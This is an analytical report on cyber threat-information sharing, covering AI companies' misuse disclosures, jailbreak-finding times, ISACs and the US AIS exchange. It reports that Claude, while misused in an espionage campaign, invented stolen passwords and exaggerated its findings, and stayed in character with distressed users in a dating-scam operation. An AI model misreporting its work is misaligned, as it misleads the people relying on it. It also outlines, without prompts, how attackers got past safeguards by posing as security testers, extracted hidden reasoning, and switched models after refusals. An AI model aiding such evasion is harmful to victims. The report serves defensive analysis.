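Flaws in open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers, have probably been found faster than they have been fixed. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in such software, which the security firm VulnCheck analysed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November 2026 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

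Some of the findings were of little use to the people who had to check them. The ledger lists 1,654 as duplicates, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of reporting programmes, including curl's, to backlogs. AI has made reports much easier to produce, but a person still has to read each one.

However, the ledger is a poor guide to Glasswing as a whole. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and found only part of the criticism justified. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also search their own products and can fix flaws without announcing them, and those fixes don't appear in the ledger. A large company with paid engineers may be keeping up while a volunteer project falls further behind.

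### Correcting an AI model

AI models also need repairs when somebody finds a jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that overcomes a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the time needed for biological misuse requests rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The time went from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

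This is good news for defenders, but it covers only one kind of misuse, and protection varies between companies. The testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. The need for several hours of expert work will stop most casual users, which fits forum members' complaints that jailbreaks had become hard to find. It won't stop a determined group. The figure also measures only the time needed to find a jailbreak, not the time needed to copy one.

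A company can repair a hosted model, one that runs on its own servers, much faster than organisations can patch their software. When its engineers change a filter, the change applies to all users at once, and no customer has to test or install anything. This removes most of the 43 days, leaving the time the company takes to notice the jailbreak and build a fix that doesn't block ordinary users.

None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can publish a safer version but can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers. Owners of unpatched ordinary software usually want the patch and are just slow to install it, but someone who misuses a downloaded model doesn't want the repair and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer also receives no logs, so it may never learn about the misuse.

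For this reason, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that limiting access to the strongest hosted models no longer achieves much. That goes too far as long as the hosted models are ahead, because defenders can use them to find flaws before attackers have an equally good downloadable model. But the head start only helps if somebody repairs the flaws in time, which looks doubtful for open-source software at the pace VulnCheck recorded.

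## AI companies' own reports on misuse of their models

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can read users' requests, and since early 2024 several companies have published some of what they found. A typical report describes a campaign the company stopped, who seemed to be behind it and what they wanted from the model. The reports cover state spies, hired propagandists and other people who have little reason to discuss their work on a forum.

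### What the companies publish

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its newest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers campaigns that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. Anthropic gives each group a code, such as GTG-1002, so that people can refer to it without knowing its members' names.

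OpenAI publishes more often, and some of its reports cover a single campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) collected several cases in February, and another report followed in June. In August the company banned accounts used for romance and investment fraud in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month it described a Russian propaganda campaign, and on 8 October it published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

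Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on Mandiant's work for victims as well as on the use of Gemini, Google's own model. Microsoft often sees the attack rather than the prompts. Data Privacy and Security Insider noted that Microsoft published its report "AI as tradecraft" on 6 March 2026. VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* gives examples from the report, including North Korean workers who used AI to invent identities and fit them to job adverts. Microsoft inferred that one group had used AI to write code partly because the code contained emoji, which is reasonable but weak evidence, since attackers also copy code from other people.

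Most of these reports describe individual cases. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most common use, in 67.3% of the accounts, was writing malware and other attack tools. These figures are a better guide to what attackers usually do than a handful of cases, but they leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

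### From detection to publication

Six recent cases show how much the companies disclose about timing. The first four come from Anthropic and the last two from OpenAI's October report.

| Case | First dated activity | Detection | Ban | Publication | Told privately | What others could act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, GTG-1002 | No date | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | Victims, authorities, industry partners | Outline of the methods |
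| French firm's fake news sites, GTG-54002 | June 2025 | No clear date | December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | No one named | Sample of sites and accounts, a shared hosting identifier |
| Malaysian election platform, GTG-84005 | May 2026 | No date | May to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | No one named | Sites, server addresses, fake accounts |
| Fake dating apps | April 2026 | No date | April to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Other AI companies, Apple, Google | Sites, a server address, app names |
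| Russian front organisation in Latin America | May 2026 | No date | By 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Authorities | Name of the organisation and its fake head, outline of the methods |
| Iranian fake journalists | July 2025 | No date | By 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Authorities | Mainly a story, without the outlets' names |

Only the Chinese espionage case has a usable detection date. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) puts detection in mid-September. Malpedia, an online library for malware researchers, dates the report's publication to 13 November in its entry of the same title (2025). Anthropic published about 59 days after detection, or seven weeks after it finished banning accounts. The people most affected heard much sooner, because Anthropic contacted victims and worked with authorities during the ten days of bans.

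For the other Anthropic cases, the dates give only a range for the time between ban and publication. Anthropic took about nine months to publish the case of the French firm's fake news sites if it banned the account behind them in early December 2025, and ten days if it did so at the end of the following August. The range is ten days to four months for the Malaysian platform, and ten days to just over five months for the dating apps. The dates of first activity are less useful for judging the companies, since a group may work for months before it uses a company's model or does anything suspicious with it.

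The Iranian campaign was still active shortly before OpenAI published its report. It placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The earliest article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so either OpenAI published within days of banning the accounts, or editors went on printing the articles after the ban. OpenAI hasn't named the outlets, which makes it harder for other editors to learn from their mistakes.

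Google's lag is easier to estimate. The 12 February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the last quarter of 2025, so its findings were between six weeks and four and a half months old when it was published.

Reports that arrive this late cannot stop an attack that is already spreading. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that found one successful way into an AI company and then tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A warning from the first victim would have had to reach the others within hours to help them. A late report can still help organisations look for past break-ins, but an organisation that keeps logs for only 90 days could not have checked in September 2026 for a break-in from the previous December.

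*Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's public description of its process, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Sharing comes last, and only "when relevant". In practice, the company can share earlier, as it did in the Chinese case. Waiting for attribution would make little sense if another company needs to block the same technique immediately.

Another company sometimes describes an attack method before the AI company does. Anthropic's September report describes Russian spies who took over the guest wifi systems of at least three hotel suppliers and used them to deliver malware to travellers. Microsoft had already described this method in July, so defenders could have learned of it from that report six to ten weeks earlier.

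### Copying between groups

In the Chinese espionage campaign, human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to other instances of itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals acting alone.

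The spread is probably real, but Anthropic doesn't show that anyone copied the Chinese group. It says the groups in its main hacking cases had no connection with one another. Some used public frameworks such as PentAGI, software that directs AI agents through the steps of an attack, and others built their own. Unconnected groups can end up working alike because they download the same software, or because better models make the same arrangement an obvious thing to try. Some may also have read about the method in Anthropic's report, although there is no evidence of this.

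The evidence of shared methods is somewhat better for companies accused of copying Claude. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, and Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies did this with Claude without permission. Two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek, used the same trick in the summer of 2026 to recover reasoning that Claude normally keeps hidden. Alibaba's fraudulent accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the companies bought access through the same resellers. A reseller with several such customers could pass a trick from one to another. But Anthropic hasn't shown how this trick spread, and it competes with these companies, so outside confirmation would matter a lot.

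Anthropic found one person building a course on running propaganda campaigns with AI. In other campaigns, the people producing content didn't have to learn much, because the model wrote from a central set of instructions. They didn't need to know one another either. This arrangement is similar to cybercrime-as-a-service.

### Written memory

AI may have changed the last stage of learning, keeping a method when people leave, more than the earlier stages. Secret groups have usually avoided written records, but the groups that Anthropic describes wrote down a great deal. Propagandists reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A Chinese-speaking hacking group that included two undergraduates saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last had stopped. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude wrote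 up each attack as it progressed, so operators could hand work to one another.

A new member of such a group can start from the files instead of spending months beside an experienced colleague. But the files also pass through the AI company's servers. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. The Russian operators in Latin America mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports helped OpenAI reconstruct the campaign, and Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they gave information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

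A group can avoid a company's monitoring by running a downloaded model on its own computers. The company reports therefore describe groups that accepted the risk of using a hosted model, and probably make attackers look more careless than they are on average.

### Ordinary tools

The companies agree that most attackers use familiar methods. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic found mostly open-source tools that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. OpenAI found that the Russian and Iranian campaigns closely resembled complex propaganda campaigns from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) had made the same point in February about websites and social media accounts.

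Anthropic went further in September and wrote that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely novel technique. That seems inconsistent with some of its own cases. The hacking group with the undergraduates found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A French-speaking hacktivist used an undocumented WordPress flaw to break into at least four websites. Anthropic presumably means that these were new examples of known kinds of flaw. But defenders can't install a patch for a flaw that nobody has reported, even if its type is familiar.

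On balance, the reports fit the forum evidence that misuse communities rarely invent methods, though a few groups now use AI to search for flaws continuously. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the hacking cases as cheaper versions of existing attacks. Cheaper attacks can still do more harm because they make small organisations worth attacking.

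### Moving from one model to another

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. On the fake dating apps, for example, Claude played thousands of invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the operators had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. No single company could see the whole fraud. Anthropic says even the conversations it saw looked like ordinary role-play, and it passed its findings to the other companies.

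Besides using several models at once, misusers may switch to another company's model after a ban or a refusal. The clearest example of switching is Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic accuses of distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. Misusers need only one model with weak enough safeguards, and in this case Anthropic itself offered one of them.

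Attackers more often seem to return to the same model through another account. Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Someone running a fake-news business in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Others use stolen API keys, which let a program use an AI service at the owner's expense. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, and a criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

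Banning an account therefore does much less to prevent misuse than changing the model's safeguards, since the person keeps the method and can buy another account. The reports can't show how often people switch to another company's model, because each company loses sight of them when they leave. To measure that, several companies would have to compare their bans in private.

### What outsiders can check

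AI companies choose which cases to report, and Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse. Readers therefore can't use these reports to estimate how common a kind of attack is or whether it is growing. If a method appears in four cases in one report and nine in the next, it may have spread, or the company may have assigned more investigators to it.

Outsiders can check very little about the hacking cases. The November 2025 report has no indicators of compromise in its text and doesn't name the roughly 30 organisations that the Chinese group targeted. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It based its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on the speed and number of requests, but published no data that would let anyone repeat the calculation. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but publishing anonymous request counts would not have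 exposed them.

Propaganda is easier to check because its makers want people to see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, also reported that the institute used real researchers' names. These reports support OpenAI's account of the deception but don't independently prove that Russians were behind it.

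Outside investigators sometimes know about a campaign before the AI company does. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a propagandist in the Central African Republic. The project also independently confirmed who was involved.

The size of a campaign's effect is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from the people running it. The Malaysian platform's control panel recorded millions of views for one official, which Anthropic couldn't verify. The Russian operators in Latin America reported their successes to their superior, and so had a motive to exaggerate. OpenAI found fact-checks and official denials of some of the operation's propaganda claims, which is much better evidence that those claims had spread. It placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of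 how far propaganda spreads, and had never disrupted one at that level before.

### Who gains from the publicity

The reports also advertise the companies that write them. In November 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers had misused also make Claude crucial for defence, and urged security teams to try AI in their work. The September report accuses several competitors of theft and fraud.

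OpenAI devoted a report to Chinese-origin accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It placed this campaign in Category One, the lowest on the scale, and found that most of the posts drew little or no engagement. In a related report on posts against American data centres, OpenAI argued that the campaign was significant because data centres are a foundation of US technological leadership. OpenAI has its own interest in the subject because it needs many data centres. Readers could easily conclude from the report that opposition to them is largely foreign, although OpenAI acknowledged that the campaign exploited existing public concerns.

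But the reports also include details that reflect badly on the companies' own models. Anthropic admitted that Claude had stayed in character in nearly every dating-app conversation it sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress. It also reported that Claude had invented stolen passwords and exaggerated its findings during the Chinese espionage campaign. These admissions make it unlikely that the companies are making cases up. Any distortion is more likely to be in which cases they choose and how much importance they give them.

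### How much detail would help attackers

The usual reply to requests for more data is that detail would teach attackers, which is a good reason to keep some things private, especially the exact wording that got past a safeguard. A reader could paste that wording into the same model before the company fixes the weakness, or into another company's model that shares it. Players of Tensor Trust reused attacks in much this way. Anthropic seems to follow roughly this rule. It told readers that the Chinese group had posed as security testers working for legitimate firms, but didn't publish the prompts. It also described publicly how the dating apps had got past Apple's and Google's reviewers, but identified the apps' publishers only to those two companies.

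The argument is much weaker for indicators. Nobody can learn to build a fake news site from a list of them. Publishing the list does show the operators what investigators know, so they may move to new addresses, but they already know something went wrong because they lost their accounts. The bigger problem is that indicators go out of date quickly. The Russian group that attacked hotel wifi had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. If that becomes common, a file fingerprint published months after an attack will be of very little use.

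The argument that publishing details helps attackers is very weak when applied to dates. The banned group knows when it lost its accounts, so publishing that date would tell it nothing new. A detection date might show other attackers how long a campaign can go unnoticed, but Anthropic gave one in November 2025. If companies gave the dates of first misuse, detection, ban and private warning for every case, outsiders could measure whether defenders are getting faster, which they can currently do for almost no company.

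### What defenders can do with the reports

Different defenders need different things from the reports. Social media companies can use lists of fake accounts, and security teams can search their logs for server addresses. Other AI companies mostly need to know what the requests looked like, since the people they are looking for may use new addresses and names.

Anthropic's September report describes some patterns that an engineer at another AI company could search for within hours of reading it. A French firm's prompts always specified the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. A Bangladeshi operator's program requested batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The operators could also read the report and change these patterns in a few minutes, so a private warning to other companies before publication would be more useful.

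Some professionals use the reports. Malpedia catalogues Anthropic's reports by group code, which helps researchers connect cases, and Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, used the analysis of 832 accounts to write advice on risk. Neither example shows that anyone stopped an attack because of a report. The companies don't publish how many recipients acted on their indicators, and no outside study has measured this.

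The reports are probably most useful for informing the public, governments and security managers about what attackers can now do with AI. They are more useful to working defenders than they were in 2025, because Anthropic published no indicators in its espionage report and then included them in many of its September cases. But the reports come out weeks or months late, and the people who could act fastest on a case need to be told privately before then.

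## Audits of information-sharing centres and the US government exchange

Banks, hospitals and local governments set up channels for private warnings long before AI companies needed them. In the US, the main ones are the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), each serving one sector, and a free government service that automatically passes cyber threat indicators between computers. An inspector general has reviewed the government service five times, so outsiders know more about it than about most exchanges between defenders.

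### How a sharing centre works

An ISAC is usually a non-profit body that its members fund and govern. If a bank's security team finds an email whose attachment installs malware, for example, it might send the centre the sender's address, the file's fingerprint and a short description. The centre's analysts remove the bank's name if the bank prefers, compare the details with other members' reports, and warn everyone else by email, through a website or directly through their security software. Members also use chat groups and regular calls to ask questions that can't be answered from a list of addresses.

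Each warning carries a marking that sets how far recipients may share it. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts the information to the people taking part in the exchange. Amber allows recipients to tell colleagues and clients who need it, green allows sharing with the wider security community but not the public, and clear sets no limit. Markings make companies more willing to report embarrassing incidents and keep the details from attackers. But a recipient who wants to share a warning more widely than its marking allows has to ask the source first, while anyone can copy a forum post without asking.

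Government secrecy restricts sharing in the same way, but more strictly. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a few companies that run critical infrastructure. It shared none in 2024 because it had decided that the results did not justify the cost of the technology and staff. These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

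### Banks, hospitals, towns and telecoms companies

The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999, and US bank regulators recommended in 2014 that institutions of every size join it. Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals, insurers and makers of drugs and medical devices, dates from 2010. Both are private bodies that publish little about what their warnings achieve, so the best public evidence of their value is that members keep paying. That evidence is weak for banks, which may join partly because their regulators want them to.

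The hospital chain Ascension discovered a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024. Two days later, Health-ISAC sent members a bulletin about Black Basta, the criminal group that news reports linked to the attack, and the FBI, CISA and other agencies published an advisory about the group. That was quick for a response to one incident, but Black Basta had been active since April 2022 and had already hit more than 500 organisations, so the advisory came too late for most of its victims.

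The Multi-State ISAC, founded in 2003 and run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state and local governments, many of which have no security staff. Membership used to be free because the federal government paid most of the cost, and more than 18,000 organisations had joined. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from its support, and on 30 September it ended the funding agreement. The ISAC now charges for membership.

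Charging members reduces free riding, but those most likely to leave are small towns and school districts, which contribute few warnings and need them most. The federal money worked like the subsidy economists recommend for a public good, and its loss leaves more poorly defended systems for attackers to find.

While one centre was losing its funding, the richer communications sector started a new one. According to McCann (2026), in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, eight companies, including AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, launched the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC in May 2026. The centre's director, Valerie Moon, previously worked at CISA and the FBI, and the founders' security chiefs make up its first board. It builds on a joint centre that government and industry have run since 1984.

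The security chiefs of the eight large companies sit on the same board, so they can easily notice if one company stops contributing. Noticing this was the main difficulty in the six-firm sharing game. The weak point is likely to be the smaller carriers, which can give attackers a way into the same national network. The centre is too new to have a track record.

### The government's exchange

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) started in 2016. Participants sign the terms, set up a server and connect it to their security equipment. When one submits an indicator, software checks it for personal information and refers anything suspicious to a human reviewer. CISA then passes the indicator to the other participants without naming the source. CISA describes the process as real-time, so AIS should spread warnings about as fast as defenders can.

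Yearly figures from DHS OIG show how much participants shared and how many of them there were.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) | Federal participants | Other participants | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 33 | 155 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 33 | 219 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 45 | 223 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 52 | 252 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 21 | 129 | 150 |
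| 2022 | 0.8 | 18 | 117 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 17 | 71 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 18 | 87 | 105 |

Two organisations account for most of the changes in the number of indicators shared since 2021. One federal participant had been supplying about 9 million indicators, and when it stopped in 2022, the collection reserved for federal agencies shrank by 99%. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one.

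The yearly totals add up three separate collections, so an indicator in two of them appears to be counted twice. The platform contributed about 4.4 million indicators to the public collection and about 4.4 million to the federal one, which suggests that they were largely the same indicators. If so, the 10.3 million for 2024 may represent little more than 5 million different ones. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.45 million, compared with 1.05 million in 2023. Sharing by the other participants therefore grew by a little under 40%, and the tenfold increase came from the platform, which was a new member.

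DHS OIG reasonably regards this reliance on one contributor as a weakness, since the platform could leave as the federal participant did. However, the platform gathers its indicators from its own customers, so its single connection may represent many companies. The drop in participants may also be less serious than it looks, because participants include ISACs, which can pass indicators on to their members, and some federal agencies receive AIS data through another CISA service.

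*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) as mainly distributing indicators from government agencies. That was no longer true in 2024, when one company supplied most of the volume.

### Why participants left

AIS lost half its participants in 2021, including 31 of its 52 federal ones. DHS OIG attributes the loss mainly to CISA doing too little to recruit and keep participants. It recommended a recruitment strategy in 2024, and a year later CISA still hadn't finished putting one in place.

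Weak recruitment explains why few organisations joined better than it explains why so many left. The obstacles that CISA officials described to the inspectors are more useful for understanding the departures. Many commercial security products don't properly support the format in which AIS sends indicators, so staff can't load them into the tools they already use. Recipients also struggle to pick out the indicators that matter to their own sector. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, and some organisations avoid unsorted lists and use shorter ones made for their industry.

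In March 2022, CISA released a new version of the system that gives each indicator a score, which recipients can use to filter out doubtful ones. CISA switched off the old version in May 2023, and the number of participants fell from 135 to 88 that year. DHS OIG doesn't connect the two events, but organisations that hadn't moved to the new version may have dropped out then.

Federal agencies had other reasons not to share information. Some would share only with other agencies, some didn't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and some thought they had nothing unique to offer. The last group may be right, since an agency that buys the same commercial threat reports as everyone else has little to add.

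Legal risk explains very little of the decline. Companies had uninterrupted statutory protection from liability for sharing indicators from December 2015 to September 2025, and AIS lost two-thirds of its participants in the middle of that period.

The inspector general's staff asked 135 organisations for their views on AIS, and only 10 replied, all of them private. None of the 25 federal bodies replied. The 10 called AIS useful and effective, but an organisation that relies on a service is more likely to answer questions about it than one that connected years ago and forgot about it, so these replies are poor evidence about the other 125.

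AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. CISA told the inspectors in 2025 that it had no near-term plans to close the service and agreed to weigh the costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

### Whether more lists mean better coverage

Sharing is most valuable when organisations know different things. Academic studies from before ChatGPT measured how much threat feeds, the regularly updated lists of indicators that companies sell or give away, overlap. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared dozens of public and commercial feeds and found that most had very little in common. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading vendors whose services many organisations can't afford. Both vendors tracked the same 22 hacking groups, but their indicators for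 those groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average.

With so little overlap, the two vendors had a lot to learn from each other. As a rough estimate, if each had seen a random sample of a group's addresses and files, and only 3% of one vendor's sample appeared in the other's, then each would know about 3% of everything the group used. Buying both feeds would raise that to about 6%. The true coverage is probably higher, because vendors don't sample at random. One may have most of its customers in Europe and the other in Asia, which would also keep the overlap low.

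The feeds were also slow. When an indicator did appear in both, it reached one vendor's feed about a month after the other's, on average. Forum members complained that a public jailbreak usually lasts a week at most, so a warning that arrived a month late would be useless.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. This fits what CISA heard about AIS, since a service that sends millions of unsorted indicators uses up recipients' limited time.

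In 2020, volunteers ran a much larger effort, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Its more than 4,000 members collected websites that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic, and the coalition gave away the resulting blocklist. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping Hands* that most of the list came from existing industry sources and that many of the members' own submissions never made it onto the list.

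The reason was the coalition's quality check, which accepted a website only if enough established security products had already flagged it as malicious on a service called VirusTotal. The check kept false alarms low, but it also rejected websites that nobody else had noticed yet, where a warning is most useful. The list drifted towards ordinary phishing, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it was related to COVID-19.

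The coalition did add something in the small COVID-related part of its list. Existing systems already covered 25.1% of those websites when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. About three-quarters of the COVID-related entries were therefore new, which is good evidence that a crowd of volunteers can find things that professionals miss. It also suggests that a sharing body should send out unconfirmed warnings, clearly labelled, instead of waiting for several others to confirm them.

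All three studies are at least four years old, and file fingerprints probably go out of date faster now that some attackers use AI to rebuild their malware.

### What the 2015 Act protects

According to CRS, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies share information about threats and defences with one another and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and from antitrust liability, which matters because competitors who exchange information can look like a cartel. The public can't obtain the shared information through disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

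The Act doesn't oblige anyone to share. Nor does it mention AI, a gap that matters more for AI companies than for banks.

Congress has let the Act lapse twice since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Its protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025 or from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes the dates from CISA's guidance. After the second lapse, Congress extended the Act to the end of September 2026. A further funding bill moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

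Almost nobody in the dispute opposes the Act itself. Both parties, the Trump administration's senior cyber officials and 35 business groups that wrote to Congress on 1 November support a ten-year renewal. The House of Representatives included one in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version contains no renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

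The main obstacle to a long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any such renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to how CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, tried to influence platforms' handling of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election under the Biden administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

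As of 5 December 2026, the Act was due to expire in six days, on the same day that government funding runs out. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) reported that senators expected another temporary funding bill, lasting until February or March. Every extension so far has come through funding legislation, so the most likely result is a few more months of protection and then another deadline. If Congress misses the funding deadline, the Act will probably lapse for a third time.

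### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

Most of the evidence is opinion. The accounts from 2025 described lawyers getting more involved and sharing slowing but not collapsing. A year later Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were considering starting to share or sharing more.

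Daniel's members are security firms that had agreed to exchange threat intelligence long before the first lapse, so they were among the least likely to stop. He can see much less of what happens at companies that never joined. The business groups, which want the law renewed, argued in their letter that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. They may be right, but legal certainty is not enough, since AIS declined even under full legal protection.

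CRS warned that the market for security services, in which one company monitors another's systems, might collapse without the Act. Nothing like that happened during the lapses, though six weeks may be too short for companies to cancel contracts, particularly if they expect Congress to restore the law.

Comparing monthly AIS counts from before and after 1 October 2025 would test the effect of the Act's lapse, but the inspector general's figures stop at the end of 2024. The Act required the inspector general's reviews only until September 2025, so there may be no requirement to publish figures for the period after the lapse.

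Even those counts would be hard to interpret. The private platform supplied about 86% of the 2024 total, so if it had left in October 2025 for unrelated reasons, the lapse would have appeared to cause a collapse in sharing. At the start of that month, much of the federal government also shut down and the state and local centre lost its federal funding. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from CISA since the Act first expired, but he attributes this to cuts in staff and funding.

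An international ISAC could run a better test by using its own records to compare how many warnings its US and foreign members sent before and after 1 October 2025. The lapse affected foreign members much less, so if only US members sent fewer warnings afterwards, the lapse would be a plausible reason.

Until somebody does this, the most reasonable reading is that the lapses made little difference to companies that already shared and may have discouraged some that didn't share.

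### Voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting

Congress also passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious incidents and ransom payments. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules, and Bureaucracy Times reported that the White House had been reviewing them since 1 October 2026. This reporting is mandatory, unlike participation in AIS, but the reports go only to the government and only after an attack. They would help the next victim only if CISA turned them into warnings quickly.

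CRS raises the option of also requiring some organisations to share under the 2015 Act, such as security firms and cloud providers that see attacks on many customers. That seems better than requiring everyone to share, because a few large contributors already supply most of the indicators. But a requirement would not fix the filtering and software problems that made participants leave AIS.

### Counting messages

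Just before the 2015 Act first lapsed, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the policies under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing. Its evidence was that seven agencies had written the required procedures, removed personal information and built tools for exchanging indicators. This shows that the agencies obeyed the law, but not how much sharing would have happened without it. CRS notes that the Department of Homeland Security was already working on AIS under other powers before the Act passed.

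In November 2026 GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity*, a broader assessment based on literature, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It found that AI increases the reach and speed of traditional attacks, and several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Better sharing of threat information is one of its 16 unranked policy options.

Its two example attacks suggest that sharing would help in some cases and hardly at all in others. In February 2026 an unskilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. Security staff have known for decades that they should fix weak passwords, so another warning would have added little. In the June case, an attacker set AI agents to read security research, pick out new techniques and test malware against various security products.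 The attacker was learning from defenders' own publications, so it would have been safer to share the details through private channels with strict markings.

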